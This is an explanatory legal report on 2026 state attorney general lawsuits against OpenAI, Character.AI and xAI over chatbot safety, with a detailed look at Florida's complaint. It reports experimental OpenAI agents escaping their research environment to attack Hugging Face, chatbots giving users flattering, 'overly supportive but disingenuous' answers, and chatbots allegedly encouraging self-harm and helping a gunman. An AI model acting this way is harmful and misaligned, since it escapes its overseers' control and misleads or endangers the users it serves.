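# State attorney general lawsuits over the release of AI models, and how far developers' safety controls protect them

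## What state attorneys general can do, and what counts as a safety control

In 2026, US states began suing AI developers over the safety of their models. On 8 January, Kentucky brought the first state lawsuit over chatbot harm, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids’ Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026). The suit concerned Character.AI, an app in which people chat with computer-generated characters. Florida sued OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, on 1 June. Eight more states sued OpenAI on 14 October, Texas later that month, and California on 16 November.

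The states allege, broadly, that the companies released or tested models without adequate safeguards while assuring the public that the safeguards were in place. Associated Press' *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) reports that OpenAI responded to the October suits by saying it has built protections for children into ChatGPT and will continue to do so. How much such a reply helps in court depends a good deal on who is suing and under which law.

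### Where the power to sue comes from

An attorney general is a state's chief legal officer, elected in most states, and can sue a company on behalf of the state and its people. The state itself is the plaintiff, so no customer has to come forward. California's case against OpenAI is in the name of the People of the State of California, and the Kentucky Attorney General's *Complaint* is in the name of the Commonwealth *ex rel.* ("on the relation of") its attorney general.

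Most of the AI suits rest on consumer protection statutes, which every state has and which prohibit unfair or deceptive business practices. Florida's is the Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act (FDUTPA), Texas's is the Deceptive Trade Practices Act (DTPA) and California's is the Unfair Competition Law (UCL). Legislatures wrote these laws long before chatbots existed, but the wording is so broad that this matters little. A promise to parents that a product is safe for teenagers is an advertising claim, whatever the product. *OpenAI and the Multistate AG Investigation*, by the commentator theinnovationattorney, cites a February 2025 analysis by the National Association of Attorneys General on applying existing state laws to AI. The analysis identified consumer protection statutes, children's privacy laws and data protection statutes as the main tools. Kentucky Lantern's *Kentucky attorney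 general’s lawsuit says AI company ‘preys’ on youth* (2026) reports that Kentucky's suit follows this approach, relying on the state's Consumer Protection Act and Consumer Data Protection Act, among other laws.

A state can also bring common-law claims, which judges developed case by case. The doctrine of *parens patriae* ("parent of the country") lets it sue to protect the health and welfare of its residents as a whole. Florida combines both routes. Its ten counts include strict liability, negligence, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks*.

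Public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with a right that the public shares. The classic cases are a blocked highway and a polluted river, and the usual remedy is abatement, an order to end the nuisance. A nuisance claim addresses a continuing danger to everyone and doesn't require that anyone bought anything. The title of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* against OpenAI lists what a state can ask for. California brings only two kinds of claim, one under the UCL and one under the section of the Civil Code that lets public officers have a nuisance abated.

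### How a state's suit differs from a private one

*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes five private suits from the same week as the eight state suits of October. Four came from individuals who say that OpenAI's products harmed them or a relative. The fifth is a proposed class action over children's data. Private plaintiffs have to show an injury of their own. Under California's UCL, for example, a private person can sue only after losing money or property, a requirement that doesn't apply to the attorney general.

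Bracewell and Syed (2026), two lawyers in private practice, report in *Texas AG Wields Consumer Protection Law Against Tech Cos* that the Texas attorney general claims the right to pursue a deceptive practice whether or not any consumer relied on it or was harmed by it. Under this interpretation, an old or obscure statement can break the law if the company's practice differs from it. Courts may narrow the interpretation, but if they accept it, anything a developer has published about its safeguards could become evidence against it.

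The advantage does not apply to every claim. Negligence still requires an injury caused by the carelessness, and fraud ordinarily requires that someone acted on the false statement. A state that brings those claims must prove much the same things as a private plaintiff.

States can also seek civil penalties, which punish a breach of the statute and go to the government. Legislatures usually set them per violation, at up to $10,000 each in Florida. When millions of people use a product, how a court counts violations matters more than the amount set for each one. States can sue individuals too. FDUTPA permits liability for corporate officers who directed or knowingly permitted deceptive practices, according to theinnovationattorney, and the Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) names Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, alongside five OpenAI entities. Texas has also sued Altman, according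 to Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*, and Kentucky has sued Character.AI's two founders.

### From a first letter to a trial

Many of these disputes begin with a letter. In August 2025, forty-four attorneys general wrote to leading AI companies about sexualised chatbot conversations with minors. In December, forty-two wrote to demand safeguards against "sycophantic and delusional outputs", meaning answers that flatter a user or feed false beliefs. Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026), an article by lawyers at the firm O'Melveny, lists both letters. A letter has no legal force of its own, but a company that has received one will find it hard to argue later that nobody had warned it. California went further with xAI, the developer of the Grok chatbot. The state opened an investigation on 14 January 2026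 and issued a formal demand to stop two days later, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI* (2026).

Attorneys general can generally issue a subpoena, a legal demand for documents or testimony, before they sue. A private plaintiff normally has to sue first, and often has to defeat an attempt to have the case dismissed, before seeing any internal documents. On 12 June 2026, New York's attorney general served OpenAI with a subpoena on behalf of a coalition of 42 states (Harvey, *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing*, 2026). An OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg Law that the company was cooperating (*OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General*, 2026).

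A subpoena is only as useful as the answers it produces. California alleges that OpenAI responded to its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. The state pleads its facts "on information and belief", meaning that it believes them but has not yet established them. A state may also run a criminal inquiry alongside the civil one, as Florida has done with OpenAI.

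A lawsuit begins with a complaint, which is a set of unproven allegations. The defendant may then try to move the case to federal court by arguing that it depends on federal law. Florida's suit went to federal court this way. Breckenridge (2026), in *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon*, reported in July that the state wanted the case back in Highlands County. A federal judge sent it back in September.

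After that, a defendant usually files a motion to dismiss, arguing that the state would have no valid claim even if every alleged fact were true. The judge therefore takes the facts as given and does not consider whether a safeguard worked. In Kentucky's suit against TikTok, which is about social media rather than AI, the Scott Circuit Court (2026) heard argument on 1 May 2025 and entered its ruling on 20 February 2026, nearly ten months later. The judge let the case go ahead, including the claim that TikTok misled parents about how well its safety and screen-time tools work, according to State AG Report's *TikTok Can’t Scroll Past Kentucky’s Lawsuit*. Kentucky has not yet had to prove that the tools failed.

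A case that survives goes into discovery, where each side must hand over documents and make witnesses available. Either side can then ask for summary judgment, a ruling without trial when the important facts are not in dispute. Any remaining claims go to trial. Many cases settle along the way, including the states' case against Meta over teenagers and social media, which settled in August 2026.

The one way a state can get a quicker result is to ask for a temporary injunction, an order that lasts until the case ends. The judge then has to look at evidence early and estimate who is likely to win.

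### The ladder of fault

Claims differ in how much fault a state has to prove. For example, an app might check users' ages before it allows sexual conversations, but children might get past the check.

Under strict product liability, the state must show that the product was defective and that the defect caused harm, not that the company was careless. The company's diligence is irrelevant in principle, but many states decide whether a design is defective by asking whether a safer practical design existed, which makes evidence about precautions relevant.

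Negligence is a failure to take the care that a reasonable person would take in the circumstances. For example, a company would be negligent if it never tested its age check with a false birth date and a reasonable developer would have.

Gross negligence is a much larger failure, and states define it differently. California's courts describe it as a lack of even scant care, or an extreme departure from ordinary conduct. Texas's statute on punitive damages also requires that the company actually knew of an extreme risk and went ahead with conscious indifference. A developer that never tested its age check might therefore be grossly negligent in California but not in Texas.

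Recklessness is conscious disregard of a serious and known risk. An example is a company that launches a model even though its own tests show twelve-year-olds getting past the safety controls and the repair is cheap. Some states treat recklessness and gross negligence as the same thing.

The highest level of fault is intent, which means that the company wants the harm to happen or knows that it is practically certain. If the wrong is a false statement, the equivalent is knowing that the statement is false.

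Consumer protection statutes don't fit this ladder neatly. A company can deceive people with a statement it believed, so it may be liable without a bad state of mind, although penalties may require one. Florida reserves its $10,000 penalties for wilful violations, but its statute treats a violation as wilful if the company knew *or should have known* that its conduct was unfair or deceptive. "Should have known" is a negligence standard, so "wilful" has a weaker meaning in a Florida complaint than in conversation.

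The same caution applies to "reckless". The headline of Common Dreams' *State AGs Sue ChatGPT Maker OpenAI* (2026) includes the words "Willful, Dangerous, Reckless, and Unlawful Conduct", but "reckless release" describes conduct and is not a cause of action. A state that believes a developer released a model recklessly has to show that the facts support a claim the law already recognises, and several of those claims require less than recklessness. Proof that the company knew of the risk can still raise the penalty or allow punitive damages.

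### Kinds of safety control

A safety control is something a developer does to limit harm from a model. These are the main kinds in the current cases:

- Testing before release. Staff or outsiders try to make the model misbehave, which the industry calls red-teaming. Character.AI told News From The States that it has "robust internal reviews and red-teaming processes".
- Training the model to refuse. The developer shapes the model itself so that it declines or redirects certain requests. In December 2025 OpenAI added principles for users under 18 to its Model Spec, the written rules for how its models should behave.
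- Filters. Separate software screens what the user types or what the model writes. Character.AI has content filters, which Kentucky alleges are ineffective or easy to bypass.
- Age checks. Character.AI announced in October 2025 that it would bar minors from open-ended chat and introduce new technology to assess users' ages.
- Warnings. Character.AI says it puts a disclaimer in every chat to remind users that a character is not a real person.
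- Monitoring. People or software watch for danger while the model is running, so that somebody can step in. Kentucky's complaint describes a child who mentioned an intention to commit suicide some 50 times without any notice to her parents.
- Isolated test environments, or sandboxes. The developer runs an experimental model on computers with restricted connections to the outside world. OpenAI uses them for models still under development.
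- Review boards. A designated group can hold up a launch. In September 2024 OpenAI announced that the Safety and Security Committee of its board would have authority to delay a release.

Several of these are asserted controls, meaning that outsiders know about them because the developer has described them in marketing, a published policy, a report to a regulator or a court filing. Even if the developer describes a filter accurately, the filter may do very little.

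Safety controls can also be removed, as forty attorneys general warned in October 2026 in the bankruptcy of Character Technologies, which owns Character.AI. The company had voluntarily restricted minors' access to some features. According to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026), the states object that these restrictions are incomplete and that a buyer could reverse them.

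It also matters whether a control operates before or after release. Release means making a model available to people outside the company, as an app, a paid service or downloadable files, so internal testing does not count. Refusal training and filters mostly limit what the public can get from a released model, while a sandbox protects outsiders from an unreleased one. The sandbox matters more when a developer switches off some other protections in testing, which it may have reason to do because a model trained to refuse will not show how dangerous it could be.

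Attorneys general do not always distinguish between releasing a model and failing to contain one. In July 2026, experimental OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts open-source AI. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, issued with a group of 15 states, says OpenAI "released" an experimental model that month. California describes agents that OpenAI should have contained in its research environment. California's account is closer to the ordinary meaning of the words, and the difference matters because a law about products on sale may not apply to a model that was never offered to anyone.

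### The suits so far

States filed at least thirteen suits against AI developers between January and November 2026, eleven against OpenAI and two against Character Technologies. One of them, Pennsylvania's suit over chatbots that pose as doctors, did not come from an attorney general. Governor Josh Shapiro announced it, and Insurance Journal's *Pennsylvania Sues Character AI, Says Chatbot Poses as Doctors* (2026) quotes him describing it as the first of its kind by a US governor. The eight suits filed on 14 October are separate cases, but the states coordinated them, used the same lawyers and included long identical passages.

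| Date (2026) and parties | Court | Main claims | Latest status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 January: Kentucky v. Character Technologies and its founders | Franklin Circuit Court | Consumer protection and data protection statutes | New state filing in October; company in bankruptcy |
| 1 May: Pennsylvania v. Character Technologies | Commonwealth Court | Unlawful practice of medicine by chatbots | Company in bankruptcy |
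| 1 June: Florida v. OpenAI and Altman | Circuit Court, Highlands County | FDUTPA, strict liability, negligence, fraudulent misrepresentation, public nuisance | Back from federal court in September; motion for a temporary injunction pending |
| 14 October: eight states v. OpenAI | Arizona (Maricopa County), Arkansas (Faulkner), Idaho (Ada), Iowa (Polk), Kansas (Shawnee), Montana (Lewis and Clark), Nebraska (Buffalo), West Virginia (Mason) | False claims of safety; collection of children's data; in Iowa, also the testing of autonomous agents, per Bernard and Hendrix | Complaints filed |
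| October: Texas v. OpenAI and Altman | Texas state court | Consumer protection law, per Law360 | Complaint filed |
| 16 November: California v. OpenAI | San Francisco Superior Court | UCL, public nuisance | Complaint filed |

Bankruptcy complicates the two Character.AI cases but does not necessarily end them. It normally freezes lawsuits against the bankrupt company, but federal law makes an exception for governments enforcing their regulatory powers. That exception does not extend to collecting money from the company. On 8 October, Kentucky made a new filing alleging that the company's chatbots advised self-harm (Horwitz, 2026, *Character.AI chatbots encouraged users to cut and starve themselves, Kentucky alleges*). By late November, attorneys general were trying to block the sale of users' chat histories (Bell, 2026, *State AGs are trying to stop Character.AI from auctioning off users'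 chat histories*).

As of early December 2026, no reported ruling in these cases has addressed whether an AI developer's safety controls were adequate. The one reported decision sent Florida's suit against OpenAI back to state court, and it settles only which court will hear the case (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). The same suit could produce the first judicial view of the controls. On 28 September, Florida asked the Highlands County court for a temporary injunction to halt OpenAI's model development (Walker and Lotz, 2026, *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development*). Digital Policy Alert's timeline of the case lists the motion as still under deliberation (2026, *Florida Attorney General lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive officer*).

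## The states' case against released chatbots

Most of the state suits concern chatbots that anyone can use. In these suits, the states argue that the developer told parents and customers its product was safe, heard from its own staff that the safeguards were weak, and released the product anyway to stay ahead of its competitors. Florida Attorney General James Uthmeier made much the same argument when he announced his suit against OpenAI, accusing the company of putting speed to market ahead of safety, disregarding repeated warnings from experts and falsely assuring users that ChatGPT was safe.

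This is a stronger case than one based only on a chatbot's terrible answer, since a product with so many users will sometimes give one. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports that OpenAI responded to the October suits partly by saying that "no system can be perfect". That reply helps a company much less if it knew about a particular weakness and advertised the opposite. Later improvements would not help it much with past harm either, because the people who were hurt used the version available at the time.

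### Florida's ten counts

Florida was the first state to sue OpenAI, in an 83-page complaint. The complaint opens with a screenshot from OpenAI's website describing ChatGPT as "built with safety in mind", according to WNYC's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over alleged safety lapses*. The entire first numbered paragraph is "Not so." About 45 pages of factual allegations follow, then ten counts.

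| Count | Legal claim | What Florida alleges |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unfair practices (FDUTPA) | OpenAI offered a dangerous product without adequate testing, warnings or age verification |
| 2 | Unconscionable practices (FDUTPA) | Users, including children, had to accept take-it-or-leave-it terms for a product without adequate safety features |
| 3 | Deceptive practices (FDUTPA) | OpenAI falsely presented ChatGPT as safe, reliable and adequately tested |
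| 4 | Unfair practices (FDUTPA), based on children's privacy rules | OpenAI collected data from children under 13 without their parents' consent |
| 5 | Negligence | OpenAI failed to design a safe product, test it adequately or warn of its risks |
| 6 | Gross negligence | OpenAI consciously disregarded a grave danger |
| 7 | Strict liability, design defect | ChatGPT is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, and safer designs were feasible |
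| 8 | Strict liability, failure to warn | OpenAI never warned that ChatGPT might suggest self-harm or violence, or cause addiction in teenagers |
| 9 | Fraudulent misrepresentation | OpenAI claimed that ChatGPT helps keep teenagers safe when it knew, or should have known, that this was untrue |
| 10 | Public nuisance | OpenAI's conduct endangers public health and safety throughout the state |

Nine of the counts are against Altman as well as the company. The fraud count is against OpenAI alone.

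Florida bases several of its claims against OpenAI on the same facts. It calls inadequate testing an unfair practice in the first count and a breach of duty in the fifth. In the third, it alleges that OpenAI lied by telling the public that it tested ChatGPT properly "while actively undermining safety in the pursuit of profit". The state could lose its most serious claims and still win the case, because a judge or jury might find that OpenAI misdescribed its testing even if it was not reckless.

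The fourth count cites the federal Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) to show what counts as unfair under Florida law. COPPA requires a company to get parental consent before it knowingly collects data from a child under 13. Florida does not sue under COPPA and disclaims any federal claim.

### "Safe by default"

The fraud count depends on a slogan that OpenAI posted on LinkedIn, "ChatGPT helps keep teens safe by default." "Helps keep" is a weak claim, since even a weak filter helps, but "by default" is stronger because a parent would probably take it to mean that the protection is on without anyone changing a setting.

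The Florida Attorney General's complaint alleges that the free version of ChatGPT has no age check and that the paid version asks for an age without verifying it. OpenAI added parental controls in September 2025, but they work only if a parent and child choose to link their accounts. Even then, ChatGPT alerts the parent only in "limited situations", and the parent cannot ask to see what information the child has given it.

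OpenAI gives a different account. WNYC quotes the company as saying that it has a tool that predicts users' ages and that it puts anyone whose age is uncertain into a more protective version. The two sides therefore disagree about what happens when a 14-year-old signs up without a parent, which investigators could quickly test.

Florida relies heavily on individual cases to show harm. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old, died by suicide after long conversations in which ChatGPT allegedly helped him plan his death and discouraged him from leaving a sign that might have led someone to step in. Sam Nelson, a teenager from Texas, died after ChatGPT allegedly told him it was safe to combine kratom, a herbal supplement, with an anti-anxiety drug. Florida also cites an experiment by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, whose researchers posed as teenagers. In a typical conversation, the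 chatbot gave a cursory warning and then a detailed plan for drug use, a very restricted diet or self-injury.

Much of this evidence predates the safeguards that OpenAI now advertises. Raine's parents sued and the Center for Countering Digital Hate published its findings in August 2025, the month before OpenAI introduced parental controls. Florida gives no date for the LinkedIn slogan, but to win on fraud it has to show that the slogan was false when OpenAI used it. Some of the research also covers chatbots in general rather than ChatGPT specifically, including a Florida Atlantic University study in which 15% of teenagers who used chatbots reported being encouraged to take risks or harm themselves.

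The timing matters less for negligence and product liability, because those claims depend on the safety of the version that Raine and Nelson used. A feature that OpenAI added afterwards could not have protected them.

The complaint also covers violence. In April 2025 a gunman killed two people and injured six at Florida State University. Florida alleges that ChatGPT told him what makes a shooting attract national coverage, when the student union was busiest and, minutes before the attack, how to operate his handgun. In April 2026 Uthmeier opened a separate criminal investigation into OpenAI over these conversations, and he has compared ChatGPT to a human accomplice. OpenAI says the chatbot only provided information already widely available online, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

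### The computing pledge

Florida also alleges that OpenAI gave its alignment research far less computing power than promised. Altman pledged to create a team working on alignment, the problem of making an AI system reliably pursue the goals that people intend, and the team was to receive 20% of OpenAI's computing power. Florida alleges that the team got between 1% and 2%, and that most of this was "on the oldest cluster with the worst chips", in the words of a researcher on the team.

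OpenAI later dissolved the team. Jan Leike, who led it, had told the board that the company ranked safety third, behind product and revenue. When he left in May 2024, he wrote publicly that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

A numerical pledge is useful to a prosecutor or regulator because company records can show whether the company kept it, but the promised and actual percentages must be measured against the same total. In July 2023, OpenAI promised 20% of the computing power it had secured *up to that date*, over four years. Its total computing power grew quickly afterwards, so that amount would soon have been a much smaller share of the total. An allocation of 1–2% could still be a clear breach, but the shortfall may be smaller than it appears.

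Under the Florida Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act (FDUTPA), the test for deception is whether a statement was likely to mislead a reasonable consumer, to the consumer's detriment. Few parents are likely to have chosen ChatGPT because of OpenAI's pledge about how it would divide up its chips. The pledge is therefore probably more useful to Florida as evidence of the company's priorities than as a false advertisement.

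### One week to test GPT-4o

The most damaging allegations concern GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT from the spring of 2024. Florida alleges that OpenAI learned early that year that Google planned to release an updated model in the spring, and then moved its own launch forward to the day before Google's. GPT-4o could handle text, images and audio, and by Florida's account it needed months of testing but got one week.

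Safety staff asked for more time to find out how the model could fail or hurt people, but Altman allegedly overruled them personally. One employee said the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe. According to Florida, the team that tests for catastrophic risks later admitted the process had been "squeezed" and was "not the best way to do it".

Florida contrasts this with OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's published policy on testing for severe risks. According to Florida, the framework required extensive evaluation of high-risk systems by highly qualified specialists and outside auditors. If so, OpenAI told the public how it would test a dangerous model, then based its testing on a competitor's schedule instead.

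The words "for high-risk systems" could weaken Florida's case, because OpenAI rated GPT-4o a medium risk in the assessment it published in August 2024. Florida would need to show either that the rating was wrong, perhaps because the testing was so short, or that the framework required more than a week's work for a medium-risk model too.

Florida also has to connect the short testing period to the deaths. It alleges that Raine and Nelson both used GPT-4o. So did Allan Brooks, whom ChatGPT allegedly persuaded over several weeks that he had made a world-changing mathematical discovery. But the team that was short of time was testing for catastrophic risks, such as help with weapons of mass destruction, while the harm to these three came from long and increasingly intimate conversations. More weeks of the same tests might not have revealed that harm, so Florida's better argument is that OpenAI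 should have been running different tests.

Florida quotes OpenAI's admission that GPT-4o had "skewed toward responses that were overly supportive but disingenuous", but this supports the state's argument less than it appears to. OpenAI published the admission in late April 2025, after Raine's death and almost a year after the model's launch, and was describing an update from the previous week. The admission confirms that OpenAI could release an excessively flattering version of the model without noticing in time. It does not show that the May 2024 version, or the one Raine used, had the same fault to the same degree.

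Florida also criticises the safety review of models other than GPT-4o. In December 2022, Altman allegedly assured the board that a safety panel had approved many features of the forthcoming GPT-4. When board members asked for proof, they found that the panel had not approved some of them. The following year, he allegedly told OpenAI's president that another model did not need a safety review, citing legal advice. When asked, the company's general counsel wrote that he was "confused where sam got that impression".

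According to Florida, OpenAI had a panel to approve features, but the chief executive could bypass it. A review board like this may have little effect as a safety control, even if a company truthfully tells the public that it exists.

### From a short test to "reckless disregard"

If Florida proves ordinary negligence, it can recover damages. Proving gross negligence would also let it seek punitive damages, which are meant to punish the defendant rather than compensate for harm. Florida's courts generally find gross negligence only where there was a clear and present danger, the defendant knew of it, and the defendant's conduct showed a conscious disregard for the consequences.

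Florida's sixth count closely follows those requirements. The alleged danger is addiction, cognitive decline, suicide and violence. To show that OpenAI knew of the danger, the state cites concerns raised by the company's scientists and a 2023 report in which OpenAI acknowledged that GPT-4 might give "advice on committing crimes". To show disregard, Florida alleges that Altman "personally pushed the rollout" of GPT-4o without sufficient safety review, and that OpenAI carried on for profit "in reckless disregard of the injuries inflicted" on the state and its citizens.

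So the short test has to prove here that OpenAI understood the danger and launched anyway, which is more than it has to prove in the negligence count. The alleged exchange between Altman and the safety staff matters so much because it would show that the people responsible for judging the risk told him they wanted more time, and that he overruled them to beat Google by a day.

Florida alleges that OpenAI's week of testing was too short, but does not identify a result from it that the company saw and ignored. Inadequate testing is harder to call conscious disregard than hiding a bad result. Florida also alleges that OpenAI was aware of the danger "or should have been aware". It is much easier to prove that OpenAI should have been aware, but that describes carelessness better than recklessness.

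The GPT-4 report also both helps and hurts Florida's case. OpenAI wrote it, so the company can hardly deny that it knew of the risks. But OpenAI also published it, which weakens the suit's claim, as summarised in PBS NewsHour's *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman* (2026), that the company concealed serious risks. Florida would answer that parents do not read technical reports and that the advertisements they do see carried no such warning.

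Florida also cites Altman's public defence of releasing models early. In an April 2025 talk, he said OpenAI learns to build safe systems through an "iterative process of deploying them to the world" while the stakes are relatively low. On this view, early release is a safety measure because it reveals problems while models are still fairly weak. Florida replies that the stakes were not low for users, and notes that Altman gave the talk on the day Raine died. The disagreement goes beyond GPT-4o, because any company that plans to learn about dangers from its customers' experience will expose some of them to harm. Florida contends that nobody warned them of this risk.

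### Where the allegations come from

In its complaint, Florida claims personal knowledge only of the defendants' public statements and alleges everything else on information and belief. It can readily prove what OpenAI promised but has yet to prove most of its allegations about the company's conduct.

| Allegation | Source that Florida gives |
|---|---|
| OpenAI advertised ChatGPT as safe for teenagers | OpenAI's website and LinkedIn posts |
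| OpenAI knew that GPT-4 might give advice on crimes | OpenAI's technical report of 2023 |
| The alignment team received 1–2% of computing power | A *New Yorker* article of April 2026, which quotes a researcher on the team |
| Altman wrongly claimed that lawyers had excused a model from safety review | The same *New Yorker* article |
| OpenAI planned the GPT-4o party before knowing if the model was safe | An unnamed employee, quoted in a press report of July 2024 |
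| The evaluation of GPT-4o lasted one week | None |
| Altman overruled staff who wanted more time | None |
| Safety came second to new products | Jan Leike's public post and press interviews with William Saunders, both former employees |
| Altman encouraged a "toxic culture of lying" | Court testimony by Tasha McCauley, a former board member, as reported in the press |
| ChatGPT encouraged suicides and helped a gunman | Complaints in private lawsuits, and press reports |

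The complaint cites the *New Yorker* article in 23 of its 128 footnotes. Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz drew on interviews with more than a hundred people for the article, so there is no reason to dismiss it. But a court will not usually accept a magazine article as proof that the events in it happened, so Florida will need the researcher's testimony, the computing records or the emails themselves.

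The most serious gap is that Florida cites nothing for its claim that Altman personally overruled the safety staff. That claim supports the case for gross negligence and helps to justify suing Altman as an individual. It may well be true. Several former employees have described the GPT-4o launch as rushed, and internal messages from those weeks presumably exist. Until Florida obtains them, its account of the most important decision in the case remains unsupported.

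Florida also has sworn testimony, which is better evidence. McCauley told a court that the board could not be confident it was receiving honest information, and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, said in a deposition that Altman showed a "consistent pattern of lying". Their testimony about how Altman dealt with colleagues makes it more believable that he disregarded a safety team, but neither addressed whether ChatGPT was safe for teenagers.

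### The eight suits of October

Eight more states sued OpenAI on a single day, four and a half months after Florida did. According to Zweifel-Keegan in *A view from DC*, their core allegation is that OpenAI broke state laws on unfair and deceptive practices by marketing ChatGPT as safe while speeding up its safety testing. Bernard and Hendrix find that these complaints share much with Florida's, including the pledge of computing power, the warnings from former employees and the claim that the chatbot flatters people to keep them talking. They also see parallels with the states' earlier cases over social media. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) notes that the suits came after Meta agreed to pay $18 billion to settle claims over children's safety.

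The October states also count among the false assurances OpenAI's original non-profit status, which it has largely abandoned, and the 12+ and 13+ age ratings it claimed for its app. An age rating is a modest safety claim, but parents see it when they are deciding whether to install an app. The states argue that the ratings helped create a façade of safety around a product whose safeguards were easy to get round.

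They also had as evidence OpenAI's admissions about the July attack on Hugging Face, which OpenAI made after Florida sued. A defendant's admission is far easier to use in court than a magazine's account of what former employees said. It is less clear what the incident proves about a chatbot for teenagers, and only Iowa brings a separate count over the testing of agents.

The suits differ mostly in the laws available to each state. Montana brings claims under its privacy law. Nebraska sues under two general laws, on consumer protection and deceptive trade practices, and under its Age-Appropriate Online Design Code Act, according to KVSH's *Hilgers Files Suit Against ChatGPT* (2026). A deception claim requires a misleading statement or omission, so a company can reduce its exposure by promising less. The design code could matter a good deal because it governs how online services must treat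 children, whatever the company has promised.

Iowa puts more weight on missing warnings and restrictions. Opsahl (2026) reports in *Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT* that Iowa alleges in its petition that OpenAI failed to warn users properly or to limit how minors use ChatGPT. Iowa relies partly on allegations from parents' lawsuits, including the claim that ChatGPT encouraged a child to commit suicide. Those allegations are also unproven, and Iowa does not strengthen them by repeating them.

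When Iowa Attorney General Brenna Bird announced the suit, she quoted a recent Politico interview in which Altman said that "the world should accept some bad things happening" in return for the benefits of AI and for people's freedom to use it. "We refuse to accept that," she said. The remark fits the states' argument well, because it suggests that OpenAI expected harm and decided it was worth it. But it is weaker as evidence, because nearly every useful technology injures somebody, and a general view about trade-offs is not an admission that the company knew of a specific danger to children and hid it.

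All eight states want financial penalties and court-ordered safeguards, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI faces lawsuits from 8 states over ChatGPT's impact on children* (2026). Each state sued in its own court under its own law, so a victory for OpenAI in Idaho would not bind a judge in Arkansas. The company may have to win the same argument many times, and one loss could encourage other states to sue.

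Most state attorneys general have not sued OpenAI so far. Of the eight who have, all but Arizona's are Republicans, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*. The group is much smaller than the 42 who took on Meta in 2023, or the coalition of 42 states behind the June subpoena that Harvey described. The others may be waiting for documents or hoping for a settlement, or they may think the case is not yet strong enough.

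### Texas

Texas sued OpenAI and Altman on 23 October in Collin County, in a petition that borrows heavily from Florida's complaint. Both states accuse OpenAI of "a web of deceit" and quote Altman's 2015 remark that AI would probably lead to the end of the world but that there would be great companies in the meantime. Bot Mutiny's *Texas Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over ChatGPT* (2026) quotes the petition's charge that ChatGPT "functions unreliably while falsely representing that reliability", and the same words appear in Florida's complaint. Florida put OpenAI's valuation at over $850 billion in June, while Texas put it at over $1.4 trillion.

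The legal claims are much narrower. Texas brings only two counts, one under its Deceptive Trade Practices Act and one under the Securing Children Online through Parental Empowerment (SCOPE) Act, a state law on protecting minors online. It does not sue for negligence, gross negligence or nuisance, so it does not have to prove that a short test caused somebody's death or that Altman was reckless. If the courts accept the state's view that it need not show reliance or injury, Texas has to prove little more than that OpenAI's statements about ChatGPT were misleading.

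Even in the narrower case, Texas wants a ban on ChatGPT for minors, $10,000 per violation and independent safety reviews, according to WBAP's *Paxton Sues OpenAI And Sam Altman Over Suicide Claims* (2026).

Ken Paxton, the Texas attorney general, was running for the US Senate when he filed the suit. Klibanoff (2026), in *Ken Paxton sues ChatGPT-maker OpenAI*, notes that Elon Musk, whose AI business competes with OpenAI, was funding the campaign. This gives OpenAI a reason to argue that Texas has singled it out while leaving a competitor alone. It doesn't make the allegations false, and Florida had already made most of them.

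### Kentucky and the late safeguard

Kentucky sued Character.AI about six weeks after the company barred users under 18 from open-ended chats, the feature that had caused the most concern. The ban took effect on 24 November 2025.

Kentucky responds that the company restricted one feature and left others in place. The Attorney General's complaint describes the change as "not a complete ban" and singles out Stories, a new feature that lets users under 18 choose characters and set up scenarios between them. Kentucky alleges that some of the results are explicit or romantic. If so, children who can no longer have sexual conversations with a character can still read such conversations between characters.

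The suit also goes beyond filters and age checks to the product's design. Bloomberg Government's article on the case highlights Kentucky's objection to the chatbot's human-like design. Florida makes the same objection to ChatGPT, calling its use of "I" and emotional language a false representation of human characteristics. This allegation is hard for a developer to answer with safeguards, because a filter can block a sexual reply or a discussion of suicide, but it does not stop a lonely child from becoming attached to a character that seems to care. If that attachment is the harm, the developer would have to change the product itself.

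Kentucky can seek penalties for what the company did before November 2025, whatever the company has changed since. Even a complete ban on minors would not have prevented this. The new restrictions matter more to whether a court needs to order changes to the company's future conduct.

A company can also see adding a safeguard late as risky, since a state may ask why it did not act sooner. To avoid discouraging repairs, courts generally do not let a plaintiff use a repair made after an injury as proof that the defendant was careless before it. But a plaintiff can often use the repair for other purposes, such as showing that a safer design was feasible if the company denies it. Character.AI's decision to end open-ended chats for minors shows that it could have done so earlier.

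### Grok and the missing safeguard

The dispute over xAI's chatbot Grok differs from the others because the complaint is about a control that was allegedly missing when the company released the tool. Around the beginning of 2026, people used Grok to turn ordinary photographs of women and children into sexual images. The harm was easy to foresee because apps that "undress" people in photographs had existed for years. Blocking such requests is among the most basic controls on an image generator.

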